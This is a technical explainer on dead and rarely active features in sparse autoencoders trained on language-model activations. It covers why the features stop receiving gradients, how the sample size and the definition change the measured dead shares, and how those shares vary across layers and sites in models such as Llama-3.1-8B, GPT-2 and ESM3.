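# Dead features in sparse autoencoders: why some layers have so many, and how they distort measured feature connections

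## What a sparse autoencoder does and how one of its features can stop working

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. The autoencoder rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list it has learned. This list is called its dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature. Ideally, a feature matches something a person can name. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

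Other features, called dead features, never activate. They can make up almost none of the dictionary or most of it. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and found that roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of them were dead. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports at most 3 dead features out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint. The share can also vary widely between layers of one model under identical settings.

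### What the autoencoder reads

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice. First an attention block brings in information from other tokens, then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. With $h_{\ell-1}$ for the stream entering layer $\ell$, and leaving out normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

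$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

There are three natural sites for reading activations: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both additions. The exact point at each site can vary. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, reads the attention heads before their final linear map, the MLP output after a normalisation step, and the residual stream after the MLP. Each autoencoder learns from one site in one layer, so covering all three sites in the 26 layers of the smallest Gemma 2 model takes 78 autoencoders, each with its own count of dead features.

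A dictionary is longer than the vector it describes because a network can represent more concepts than the vector has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five input properties in two dimensions. When the properties were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

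This packing is called superposition. It causes interference, since the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence of its neighbours. Interference does little harm when concepts seldom occur together. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, has a related result. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) recounts that a standard recovery method fails sharply once the number of measurements drops below roughly $k\log(n/k)$, for $k$ active items out of $n$. For 50 concepts present out of 32,000 possible ones, this is about 320, far less than 32,000.

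The toy model does not settle whether large language models work this way. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that they show strong superposition, in quantitative agreement with its own toy model. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to several unrelated things without it, and partly because dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Either way, nobody knows how many concepts a given layer holds, so nobody can say in advance how wide its dictionary should be.

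### Encoder, selection, decoder

Let $x$ be one activation vector. A common form of the autoencoder computes

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is feature $i$'s encoder direction $w_i$, which detects the feature by producing its pre-activation $a_i$. The selection rule $\sigma$ sets most pre-activations to zero, and its output for feature $i$ is the activation $z_i$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder direction $v_i$, which the autoencoder adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to $z_i$. All features share the bias $b$, which the autoencoder subtracts from the input before encoding and adds back at the end. Training adjusts both matrices and the bias to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ small on average over many tokens.

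Papers differ mostly in their choice of $\sigma$. The oldest of the three common rules is ReLU with an L1 penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule, which sets $z_i = \max(0, a_i)$ and adds $\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$ to the loss. The penalty makes activations sparse by pushing them towards zero, but it also shrinks the activations that should be large.

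*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. The paper's code also applies a ReLU, so negative values become zero too. TopK lets the user set the sparsity directly, but the same $k$ applies to easy and hard tokens.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$. The activation is $a_i$ if $a_i > \theta_i$, and zero otherwise. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained it by penalizing the number of active features instead of the size of their activations, so the number can vary from token to token and the penalty does not shrink large activations.

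ReLU and JumpReLU compare each feature's pre-activation with a fixed threshold, whereas TopK keeps only the k features with the highest pre-activations. Under TopK, a feature can have a positive pre-activation on every input and still never be active, because at least k other features always score higher.

### Four features and one winner

Take activations with two dimensions, a dictionary of four features, $k = 1$, and all biases at zero. The encoder directions are $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$, $w_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $w_4 = (-0.6, -0.8)$, and the decoder directions are the same. Three inputs give these pre-activations:

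| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 0.5) | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 | −2.2 | Feature 1 |
| B = (0.5, 3) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | −2.7 | Feature 2 |
| C = (4, 1) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | −3.2 | Feature 1 |

Feature 3 ranks second on all three inputs, so it is never active. With $k = 2$, or with a plain ReLU, it would be active on all of them. Feature 4 is negative on all three, so no choice of $k$ would make it active. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) calls feature 3's kind of failure dead-by-TopK and feature 4's dead-by-ReLU.

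On input A the reconstruction is $3 \times (1, 0) = (3, 0)$, which leaves an error of $(0, 0.5)$. Feature 3's decoder direction has a positive component along that error, so activating feature 3 slightly would have reduced it. Ideally, training would teach the autoencoder to do this.

### Why training does not fix it

It doesn't, and the chain rule shows why. For a single input, write $L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$, and let $s_i(x)$ be 1 if the selection rule lets feature $i$ through and 0 if it does not. The gradient on the feature's encoder direction is a product of three factors:

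$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \;=\; \underbrace{-2\,v_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})}_{\partial L/\partial z_i}\;\times\;\underbrace{s_i(x)}_{\partial z_i/\partial a_i}\;\times\;\underbrace{(x-b)}_{\partial a_i/\partial w_i}.$$

For feature 3 on input A, the first factor is $-2 \times 0.4 = -0.8$. Its negative sign means that more of this feature would reduce the error. But the middle factor is zero, so the product is zero. The same factor makes the gradient on the feature's own entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$ zero. The decoder gradient, $\partial L/\partial v_i = -2\,z_i\,(x - \hat{x})$, is also zero because $z_i = 0$.

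Even a live feature gets no gradient from the tokens on which it is zero, but the other tokens still update its weights. If a feature is zero on every input, its average gradient from the reconstruction loss is exactly zero on all of its own weights.

The sparsity penalties do not help a dead feature recover. The L1 penalty's gradient passes through the same activation function, so it is also zero when the feature is inactive. With JumpReLU, the penalty trains only the thresholds, using an approximate gradient that is non-zero only when a pre-activation falls inside a narrow window around $\theta_i$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set the window's width to 0.001, on activations scaled to a mean square of 1. Training can therefore lower the threshold of a feature that just misses it, but a feature that misses by a wide margin gets no gradient.

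A feature whose own weights get no gradient can still become active again, because its pre-activation also depends on $b$ and its rank depends on the other features. Suppose feature 1's encoder direction shrinks from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.7, 0)$. Its pre-activation on input A falls to 2.1, so TopK with $k = 1$ selects feature 3, at 2.2, even though feature 3 hasn't changed. Or suppose the shared bias drifts to $(2, 1.5)$. Feature 4's pre-activation on A then rises from −2.2 to 0.2. That is still lower than feature 1's, so TopK with $k = 1$ doesn't select feature 4, but under a plain ReLU it would be active again and start to learn.

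Simon and colleagues observed both routes in training. Dead-by-TopK features came back mainly because live features reduced their own activations. Dead-by-ReLU features depended on the bias to come back, and they stayed dead permanently when the experimenters froze it. But both routes are side effects of updates that serve the live features, and the plain reconstruction loss includes nothing designed to revive dead ones. Various remedies therefore add a training signal specifically for dead features.

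### Three things "inactive" can mean

The word "inactive" covers three different conditions, and confusing them causes trouble later on.

Ordinarily, an inactive feature is one that is zero on the current input. Sparse autoencoders are designed so that almost every feature is in this state almost all the time. In the autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so even in the smallest dictionary, with about a million features, more than 99.97% were at zero. In the table above, feature 2 is inactive on A and C, and there is nothing wrong with it.

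Some features activate only rarely. If we add a fourth input D = (2, 2) to the example, features 1 and 2 score 2.0 each, feature 3 scores 2.8, and feature 3 activates for the first time. If inputs like D appear once in a million tokens, feature 3 is rarely active rather than dead, and it may well be the only feature in the dictionary that represents some uncommon concept. A check on ten thousand tokens would almost certainly find no activations of it.

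A dead feature is one that activates on no input in a stated sample. The definition has to include the sample because, with the same weights, feature 3 is dead on {A, B, C} and alive on {A, B, C, D}. The literature uses the term more loosely. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) counts features that "never or rarely activate" as dead, and Barez and colleagues do much the same. Numerical thresholds also differ from paper to paper, so two published shares of dead features may not measure the same thing.

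### What dead features cost

Dead features most obviously reduce the number of concepts a dictionary can represent. Simon and colleagues point out that a dictionary of 32,000 features can represent at most 9,600 concepts if 70% of its features are dead. That limit assumes one concept per live feature, and duplicates among the live features would lower it further. If the layer holds more concepts than that, the live features have to represent several each, which brings back the mixing that the autoencoder was supposed to undo.

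Reconstruction suffers too. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they took no countermeasures, and report substantially worse reconstruction error as a result, along with wasted computation. (A dead feature takes up as much memory as a live one.)

Making the dictionary bigger is an inefficient way to get more live features. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared standard autoencoders with about 16,000 and 49,000 features at the same sparsity, on layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The dead share rose from 77.4% to 89.4%. These figures imply that tripling the width increased the number of live features by less than half, from roughly 3,600 to roughly 5,200.

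Researchers also want to know how the features in one dictionary relate to those in another. A feature connection is a measured relation between two features, usually in different layers. Either they activate on the same inputs, their weights are similar, or changing one changes the other. For example, Cunningham and colleagues started from a layer-5 feature for text inside parentheses and looked for the features in earlier layers that cause it to activate.

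## Counting dead and rarely active features

Counting dead features is cheap. Run the model over $N$ tokens of text, encode every activation with the trained autoencoder, and keep one counter per feature that goes up by one whenever the feature is active:

$$c_i = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[z_i(x_t) > \varepsilon\big], \qquad f_i = \frac{c_i}{N}.$$

A feature with $c_i = 0$ is dead on this sample. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) calls the frequency $f_i$ the feature's density. Counting doesn't require storing the activations, so a sample ten times as long takes ten times the running time and no extra memory.

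The result depends on the text, on $N$ and on the threshold $\varepsilon$, which is usually zero or close to it. With TopK, a count of selections can differ from a count of non-zero values. If fewer than $k$ pre-activations are positive, TopK can select a feature whose value the ReLU then sets to zero, so the feature is selected but not active.

TopK also provides a simple check on the code. If exactly $k$ of $n$ features are active on every token, the frequencies must average $k/n$, which is about 0.8% with the default settings of Simon and colleagues ($k = 64$ and 8,192 features). A higher average means there is a bug, while a lower one means some tokens had fewer than $k$ positive pre-activations.

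### How many tokens are enough

Suppose a feature is active on each token with probability $p$, independently of the other tokens. The probability that it stays silent over $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

| Feature is active on | Silent over 100,000 tokens | Silent over 1 million | Silent over 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 100,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | practically never |
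| 1 token in 1 million | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 token in 10 million | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A sample of 100,000 tokens will usually miss a feature that is active once in a million tokens, while a sample of 10 million will almost certainly catch it. Even 10 million tokens will miss more than a third of the features that are active once in 10 million. A feature with no activations in $N$ tokens probably has a frequency below $3/N$, because a feature with that frequency would have only about an $e^{-3} \approx 5\%$ chance of never activating. If a feature never activates in 10 million tokens, its frequency is therefore probably below about 3 in 10 million, but no finite sample can show that it is zero.

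The number of tokens sampled can change the reported share of dead features a lot. If 10% of an autoencoder's features can never activate, 20% activate once in a million tokens, and the rest activate often, about 28% would be counted as dead in a sample of 100,000 tokens, but only 10% in a sample of 10 million.

Simon and colleagues found that the measured share of dead features levels off by about 100,000 examples in every type of autoencoder they checked, so few features in these autoencoders activated just under once per 100,000 examples. One likely reason is that many of the dead features have pre-activations that stay far below the level needed to activate. The researchers' formula for an untrained autoencoder illustrates this. For a layer whose average activation is ten times as large as its typical variation, raising the sample from 100,000 to 10 million examples lowers the predicted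 share of features with permanently negative pre-activations only from about 33% to 30%.

That plateau may not appear elsewhere. One of the autoencoders that Bricken and colleagues trained had a large group of features with frequencies around $10^{-7}$ and another around $10^{-5}$. On 100,000 tokens, nearly all of the first group would look dead, along with more than a third of the second. The practical test is to count dead features on $N$ tokens and again on $10N$. If the dead share falls noticeably, $N$ tokens were too few.

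The calculation also assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document are correlated. A feature for chess notation may be active on a hundred tokens of one article and on none in the next ten thousand articles. If a feature is active on $m$ tokens of each document where it appears, its $pN$ expected activations come from only $pN/m$ documents, and the probability of seeing no activations rises to about $e^{-pN/m}$. With $p$ at one in a million, $m = 100$ and 10 million tokens drawn as whole documents, the chance of missing the feature is 90% again, instead of under 0.01%. Sampling fewer tokens from each of many more documents reduces this problem. For their training set, Bricken and colleagues sampled 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them.

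### Definitions in use

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, call a feature dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens. When evaluating a trained autoencoder, Simon and colleagues call a feature dead if it never activates on 100,000 held-out examples. During training, they call it dead once it has gone 256,000 examples without activating.

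During training, the weights are still changing, so a counter records how long ago each feature was last active, and the training procedure uses it to decide which features to revive. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* counts a feature as dead after it has been silent for 10 million activations, and counts none as dead before training has gone through that many. A short window would also count some healthy features as dead. For example, a feature that is active once in 100,000 examples on average has about an 8% chance of being silent over any given 256,000, so with a window of that length, the procedure would be trying to revive about one in thirteen such features at any moment.

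Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, set a far higher bar. They count a feature as alive only if its activation exceeds $10^{-6}$ on at least 0.5% of a sample of 20,000 tokens (at least 100 tokens). The table shows how much these definitions differ. Its last column gives the frequency at which a feature has an even chance of meeting each definition's threshold.

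| Work | Rule for a dead feature | Sample | Even chance at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Never active | 10 million tokens | 1 in 14 million |
| Simon and colleagues, during training | Not active recently | Last 256,000 examples | 1 in 370,000 |
| Simon and colleagues, evaluation | Never active | 100,000 held-out examples | 1 in 140,000 |
| Stecher and colleagues | Active on under 0.5% of tokens | 20,000 tokens | 1 in 200 |

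The thresholds in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 70,000. The rule in the bottom row also limits how many features can count as alive, however good the autoencoder is. Stecher and colleagues use TopK with $k = 32$, so the frequencies of all features add up to at most 32, and at most $32/0.005 = 6{,}400$ features can reach 0.5%. The dictionary for Pythia-160M, the smaller of their two models, has 49,152 features, so at least 87% of them must fail the test.

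This makes sense for their method. They follow features from one training checkpoint to the next by comparing activations on the same 20,000 tokens, and a feature that is active on only two of those tokens gives them almost nothing to compare. But their "not alive" label depends on how many tokens a feature is active on, so their figure shouldn't be listed in the same column as a share of features that never activate.

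*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to a weather-forecasting network and uses "dead" in yet another sense. There, the term describes a case where a small set of features activates on every example and leaves most of the dictionary underused.

### The histogram and the ultra-low-frequency cluster

The fraction of features that are dead doesn't show how many others are rarely active, so it helps to plot the frequencies of all features. Because these span several orders of magnitude, the plot should be a histogram of $\log_{10} f_i$, with a separate bar for dead features, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Low frequencies are harder to measure reliably. A feature with frequency $10^{-7}$ is active about once in 10 million tokens, so its measured frequency is mostly chance unless the sample is much larger than that. Estimating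 a true frequency $p$ to within about 10% takes around 100 activations, or a sample of $N \approx 100/p$ tokens.

Bricken and colleagues plotted such histograms for autoencoders trained on a one-layer transformer, and many had two humps. In the example they show, the right-hand hump was near $10^{-5}$ and the left-hand one near $10^{-7}$. They reported informally that almost all the features in the right-hand hump made sense to a human reader, while almost none in the left-hand hump did. They called the left-hand hump the ultralow density cluster. More of the features in it died with longer training, and they describe them as "de facto dead" features that would be missed in a count of dead features.

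Counting only dead features can miss many that rarely activate. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a different one-layer model and found no dead features. But about 60% of the features had activation frequencies below $10^{-4}$, forming a clearly separate cluster in the frequency distribution. These features contributed very little, since replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 92% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions with them and 91% without them.

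Almost all the features in the cluster (97.5%) had encoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the cluster's average, so they were detecting nearly the same thing. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely. A second autoencoder with a different random seed produced a cluster with almost the same encoder direction (cosine similarity 0.96), which suggested that the direction was related to the transformer. Nanda could not work out what it meant. When he forced the weights to be perpendicular to it, a new cluster formed around another direction.

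Features that share an encoder direction tend to activate together. Nanda found one input that activated 95% of the cluster, or roughly 9,300 features. One such token in a small sample could lower the count of dead features by thousands. The usual error bar for a proportion is far too narrow here because it treats features as independent. Counting on several separate samples gives a better estimate of how much the count varies.

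Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offered an explanation the following February. Some of the transformer's neurons are only weakly active on any text. For such a neuron $j$, the value $x_j$ hardly changes, so after the autoencoder subtracts its shared bias, the encoder receives nearly the same non-zero number $x_j - b_j$ on every token. A feature that has not found a useful decoder direction makes the loss worse whenever it activates, so the gradient pushes its pre-activation down. The gradient on the encoder direction is proportional to $x - b$. On the weakly active neurons this has the same sign every time, so the updates accumulate and give the weight $w_{ij}$ the opposite sign to $x_j - b_j$. The products $w_{ij}(x_j - b_j)$ are then negative, and their sum lowers the pre-activation on every token, as an extra negative bias would. The weights on all other neurons shrink towards zero.

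The numbers $x_j - b_j$ are the same for every feature, so the failed features all drift in the same direction. These numbers come mostly from the transformer and its data, which would explain why a new random seed made so little difference. Nothing in the process aligns the decoder directions, which Anthropic describes as indistinguishable from random. The note attributes the failures to the L1 penalty, which it says suppressed these features before they became useful. It reports that experiments on larger models confirmed some implications, but describes the results as preliminary.

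A commenter on Nanda's post had proposed something similar, that these features are still dying. A feature's weights change only when it activates, so the rarer it gets, the more slowly it dies. If so, its measured frequency mainly reflects when training stopped. This fits well with the finding that longer training kills more of the cluster. It is harder to square with Nanda's own run, where the rare features became more frequent late in training, rising from below $10^{-5}$ to nearly $10^{-4}$. But he was regularly resetting features below $10^{-5}$, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

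The cut-off between the humps differs from one autoencoder to another. In Bricken and colleagues' example, the interpretable hump is at $10^{-5}$, so Nanda's cut-off of $10^{-4}$ would class even those features as ultra-low frequency.

### Rare because useless, or rare because the concept is rare

Nobody knows how often the underlying concepts occur in a language model, so a rarely active feature is ambiguous. Synthetic data avoids this problem because the concept frequencies are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions, trained autoencoders with 4,096 features on those activations, and counted dead features over 1 million samples.

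The problem showed up mainly when few features were active per input, about 15 on average. It affected BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number on each input. It was worse in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. Both had an auxiliary loss meant to revive dead features. The affected features still activated occasionally, but far less often than once per window used to declare a feature dead.

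The rarest concept in this data occurs in 0.05% of samples, so a feature that detected it properly would be active about 500 times in a million samples. A feature that is active much less often than that cannot be properly detecting any single concept in the data, though it could respond to some rare combination. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's interpretation that the autoencoders had settled into poor solutions. The L1 penalty is not the only cause of such features, since they also appeared in BatchTopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty. The L1 autoencoders had no trouble with dead features as long as the penalty increased gradually at the start of training. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which pick features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, never had any dead features.

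Some rare features are interpretable, so it would be wrong to throw them all out. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm sitting too high on a chest X-ray). It was active on only 159 samples, or 0.03%, yet its description predicted its activations with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, making it one of the most interpretable features in the dictionary. The paper found no correlation between frequency and interpretability, and a feature active on 99.3% of samples scored only 0.40.

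Bricken and colleagues could separate their two clusters, even where the humps overlapped, by plotting frequency together with each feature's encoder bias and the dot product $w_i \cdot v_i$ of its encoder and decoder directions. The dot product is how much the pre-activation rises when one unit of the feature's own decoder direction is added to the input. It should be near 1 for a feature that detects the same direction it writes. The commenter on Nanda's post noted that this holds for the frequent features in Bricken and colleagues' plot, while values for the rare cluster scatter broadly around 0. The dot products in Nanda's autoencoder looked much the same, but the rare features did not have the large negative biases that Bricken and colleagues had seen. The dot product therefore looks like a safer check than the bias.

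### Which text to count on

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders, and one of their best-studied features detects it. On a sample of purely English text, that feature could easily look dead even though nothing is wrong with it. The hemidiaphragm feature could also look dead on almost any text outside radiology. A feature that is dead on web pages may likewise become active on source code.

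A count meant to judge the autoencoder should therefore use text with the same mix of sources as its training data, but not the same passages. Otherwise a feature that responds only to one memorised passage would be counted as live. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) avoids this overlap by assigning each source to only one of three sets, used for training, estimating frequencies and evaluation. A count meant to support a later analysis, such as measuring connections between features on medical notes, should use the text of that analysis. Doing both counts is useful because a feature that is active on the general mix but inactive on the medical notes detects something the notes lack, whereas a feature that is inactive on both may be dead.

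Anyone who publishes a share of dead features should state which text they used, whether the autoencoder was trained on it, how many tokens and documents it contained, the activity threshold, and the dictionary width. They should also state whether the figure comes from the final weights or from a running counter during training. A usable statement would read: "Of 16,384 features, 9% had no activation above zero on 10 million held-out tokens, drawn from 1 million documents in the training mix; another 14% had frequencies below $10^{-5}$." The second percentage can be computed from the same counts as the first. Without it, a report on Nanda's autoencoder would show no dead features and omit the rarely active ones.

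## Comparing layers and sites: where dead features are common

Published counts of dead features don't follow a simple rule about depth. Some models have the most in their early layers, others have them mainly in the last layers, and in one experiment the residual-stream layer that had the most was in the middle. The site makes a more consistent difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 32 layers, autoencoders trained on attention outputs have many more dead features than autoencoders trained on the residual stream of the same layer.

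The Llama counts come from two sets of autoencoders. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released the first set, 256 autoencoders that cover every layer of the model. Wang and colleagues counted dead features in those with 32,768 features, then trained the second set, 54 autoencoders at three of the layers. Simon and colleagues worked mainly on residual streams in models of language, images, proteins and DNA. They compared layers within ESM3, a protein model, and trained autoencoders on one middle layer in each of several language models.

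Two older sets are mostly of historical interest. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) covers all 12 layers of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues also studied mainly residual streams, but they tried their method on MLP neurons as well.

| Model | Site | Layers | Width | Active per token | Dead means | Dead share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
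| Llama-3.1-8B, released dictionaries | All three | All 32 | 32,768 | 50 | Silent over 10 million tokens | High in every attention output and the last two MLP outputs |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new dictionaries | Attention output | 7, 15, 23 | 16,384 to 65,536 | 32 to 128 | Same | 15% to 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new dictionaries | Residual stream | 7, 15, 23 | 16,384 to 65,536 | 32 to 128 | Same | 0% to 61% |
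| ESM3 | Residual stream | Early to late | 8,192 | 64 | Silent over 100,000 held-out examples | Over 80% early, under 20% late |
| GPT-2, Pythia-410M, ModernBERT-Large | Residual stream | One middle layer each | 8,192 | 64 | Same | None in the best runs |
| GPT-2 small | Residual stream | 0 to 3 | About 25,000 | 12 to 26 | Sample not stated | 14% to 20% |
| GPT-2 small | Residual stream | 4 and 5 | About 25,000 | 33 and 44 | Sample not stated | 2.3% and 0.3% |
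| GPT-2 small | Residual stream | 6 to 11 | About 25,000 | 50 to 71 | Sample not stated | 0% |
| Pythia | Neurons inside the MLP | Middle and late | Twice the number of neurons | Varies | Too rarely active to interpret | Over half in some cases |

Most pairs of rows differ in several columns at once, so the last column is not a ranking.

### Attention outputs and the residual stream

The released Llama dictionaries are useful for comparing sites because He and colleagues kept nearly everything else the same. They used one model and one mix of text, and scaled the activations at each site and layer to the same average length. The dictionaries that Wang and colleagues examined also share a width and a sparsity level.

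*Llama Scope* (He and colleagues) did not use an auxiliary loss to revive dead features, because these were "rarely an issue" in its autoencoders. Wang and colleagues, all five of whom had also worked on *Llama Scope*, later found many dead features in the attention-output dictionaries of every layer. The two statements are partly compatible, because attention outputs account for only a quarter of the collection. The other three quarters cover the residual stream, MLP outputs, and transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. There, Wang and colleagues found the problem mainly in the last two MLP layers. But anyone who uses the attention dictionaries can't rely on the remark that dead features were rarely an issue.

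The 54 new dictionaries allow a stricter test. For layers 7, 15 and 23, counting from zero, Wang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the attention output and on the residual stream, with three widths and three values of $k$. These are the dead shares at a width of 32,768:

| $k$ | Layer 7, attention | Layer 7, residual | Layer 15, attention | Layer 15, residual | Layer 23, attention | Layer 23, residual |
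|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90.3% | 6.7% | 79.9% | 45.7% | 70.5% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 75.7% | 0.1% | 54.7% | 8.0% | 56.7% | 0.1% |
| 128 | 57.0% | 0.0% | 25.6% | 0.1% | 39.0% | 0.1% |

Across all three widths, the experiment contains 27 pairs of dictionaries that differ only in site. In every pair, the attention output has the higher dead share, by at least 15 percentage points. At layer 7, with the largest width (65,536 features) and $k = 32$, the attention dictionary has about 3,900 live features and the residual-stream dictionary has about 54,300.

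Depth can matter as much as site. At $k = 32$, the share of dead features in the residual-stream dictionary is 45 percentage points higher at layer 15 than at layer 23, while the shares at the two layer-15 sites differ by only 34 points.

The two sites also follow different patterns across the same three layers. With $k = 32$, the share of dead features in attention falls with depth (90%, 80%, 70%), while the residual-stream share rises to 46% at the middle layer and then drops to almost zero. The order of layers within one site also depends on sparsity. Layer 15 has more dead attention features than layer 23 at $k = 32$, but clearly fewer at $k = 128$. Training at only one of these sparsity levels would therefore lead to the wrong general conclusion about which layer is worse.

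All of this evidence on attention outputs comes from a single model. Wang and colleagues' matched comparison of the shares of dead features covers only Llama. However, they find that attention outputs use fewer directions than the other two sites in several model families, so a similar result in other models would not be surprising.

### Two different places in the MLP

The released Llama dictionaries for MLP outputs mostly have few dead features until the last two layers. Cunningham and colleagues reported a seemingly similar pattern in 2023. Many features in their MLP dictionaries never activated anywhere in the corpus, except in the early layers, where a large fraction were active. In some cases, fewer than half of the features in a dictionary twice as wide as the MLP were active enough for automatic interpretation.

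The resemblance is weak evidence for a general rule about late MLP layers. An MLP computes neuron activations and then maps them back to the width of the residual stream. Cunningham and colleagues read the activations before that map, whereas He and colleagues read the output after it. Wang and colleagues found dead features concentrated in only two of Llama's 32 MLP outputs. Cunningham and colleagues were still looking for a way to get more live dictionary features than neurons, in both the middle and late layers.

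"Active enough" is also a stricter test than being active once. The interpretation procedure took 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens each and skipped any feature whose activation varied within fewer than 20 of them. A feature active on one token in a million would appear in only about three fragments and fail this test, but it would almost certainly count as live under the 10-million-token rule. The share of features in the same dictionary that never activate could therefore be well below half.

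Their training method probably increased the number of dead features. They used the same matrix for the encoder and the decoder, so each feature had to detect and write the same direction. When they gave the encoder its own matrix, more features stayed alive. They also trained on only 5 to 50 million activation vectors, for one to three passes, while Wang and colleagues used 800 million tokens for each dictionary. Their result shows that dead features were already a problem at some sites in 2023, but it's much less useful for estimating how many a current autoencoder would have there.

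### Early layers, late layers and the middle

ESM3 is the clearest case of early layers having more dead features than later ones. Simon and colleagues report over 80% dead features in its early layers and under 20% in later ones, with the same autoencoder and hyperparameters. In a separate experiment on layer 24, about halfway through the model, around 75% of the standard autoencoder's features were dead at the end of training, which is much closer to the rate in the early layers than in the best late ones.

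The trend is the same but much smaller in Bloom's GPT-2 small dictionaries. About a fifth of the features are dead at layers 0 and 2, and none are dead from layer 6 on. But these dictionaries don't isolate the effect of depth, because the pressure for sparsity also changes from layer to layer.

Bloom used the same L1 coefficient $\lambda$ throughout, while the activations of GPT-2 get longer with depth. Suppose the activations in a later layer are $c$ times as large as in an earlier one but otherwise identical. An autoencoder can reconstruct them equally well by multiplying its feature activations and its shared bias by $c$. The squared error then grows by $c^2$, while the L1 penalty grows only by $c$:

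$$c^2\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + c\,\lambda\sum_i |z_i| \;=\; c^2\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\sum_i |z_i|\Big).$$

Up to an overall factor, this is the earlier layer's loss with a coefficient of $\lambda/c$. If activations are three times as long, the penalty is effectively a third as strong. Bloom credits this point to Georg Lang and says it would explain why later layers had more active features per token (12 at layer 0 and 71 at layer 9).

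A weaker penalty could also account for the whole decline in dead features. In the Llama experiment, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 reduced the share of dead features in the layer 15 residual stream from 46% to 0.1%. However, the dead share does not always fall when more features are active. Between layers 0 and 2 of GPT-2 small, the number of active features rose from 12 to 19 while the dead share stayed at 20%. To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the layer, someone would have to train autoencoders on the same layers with the number of active features held constant.

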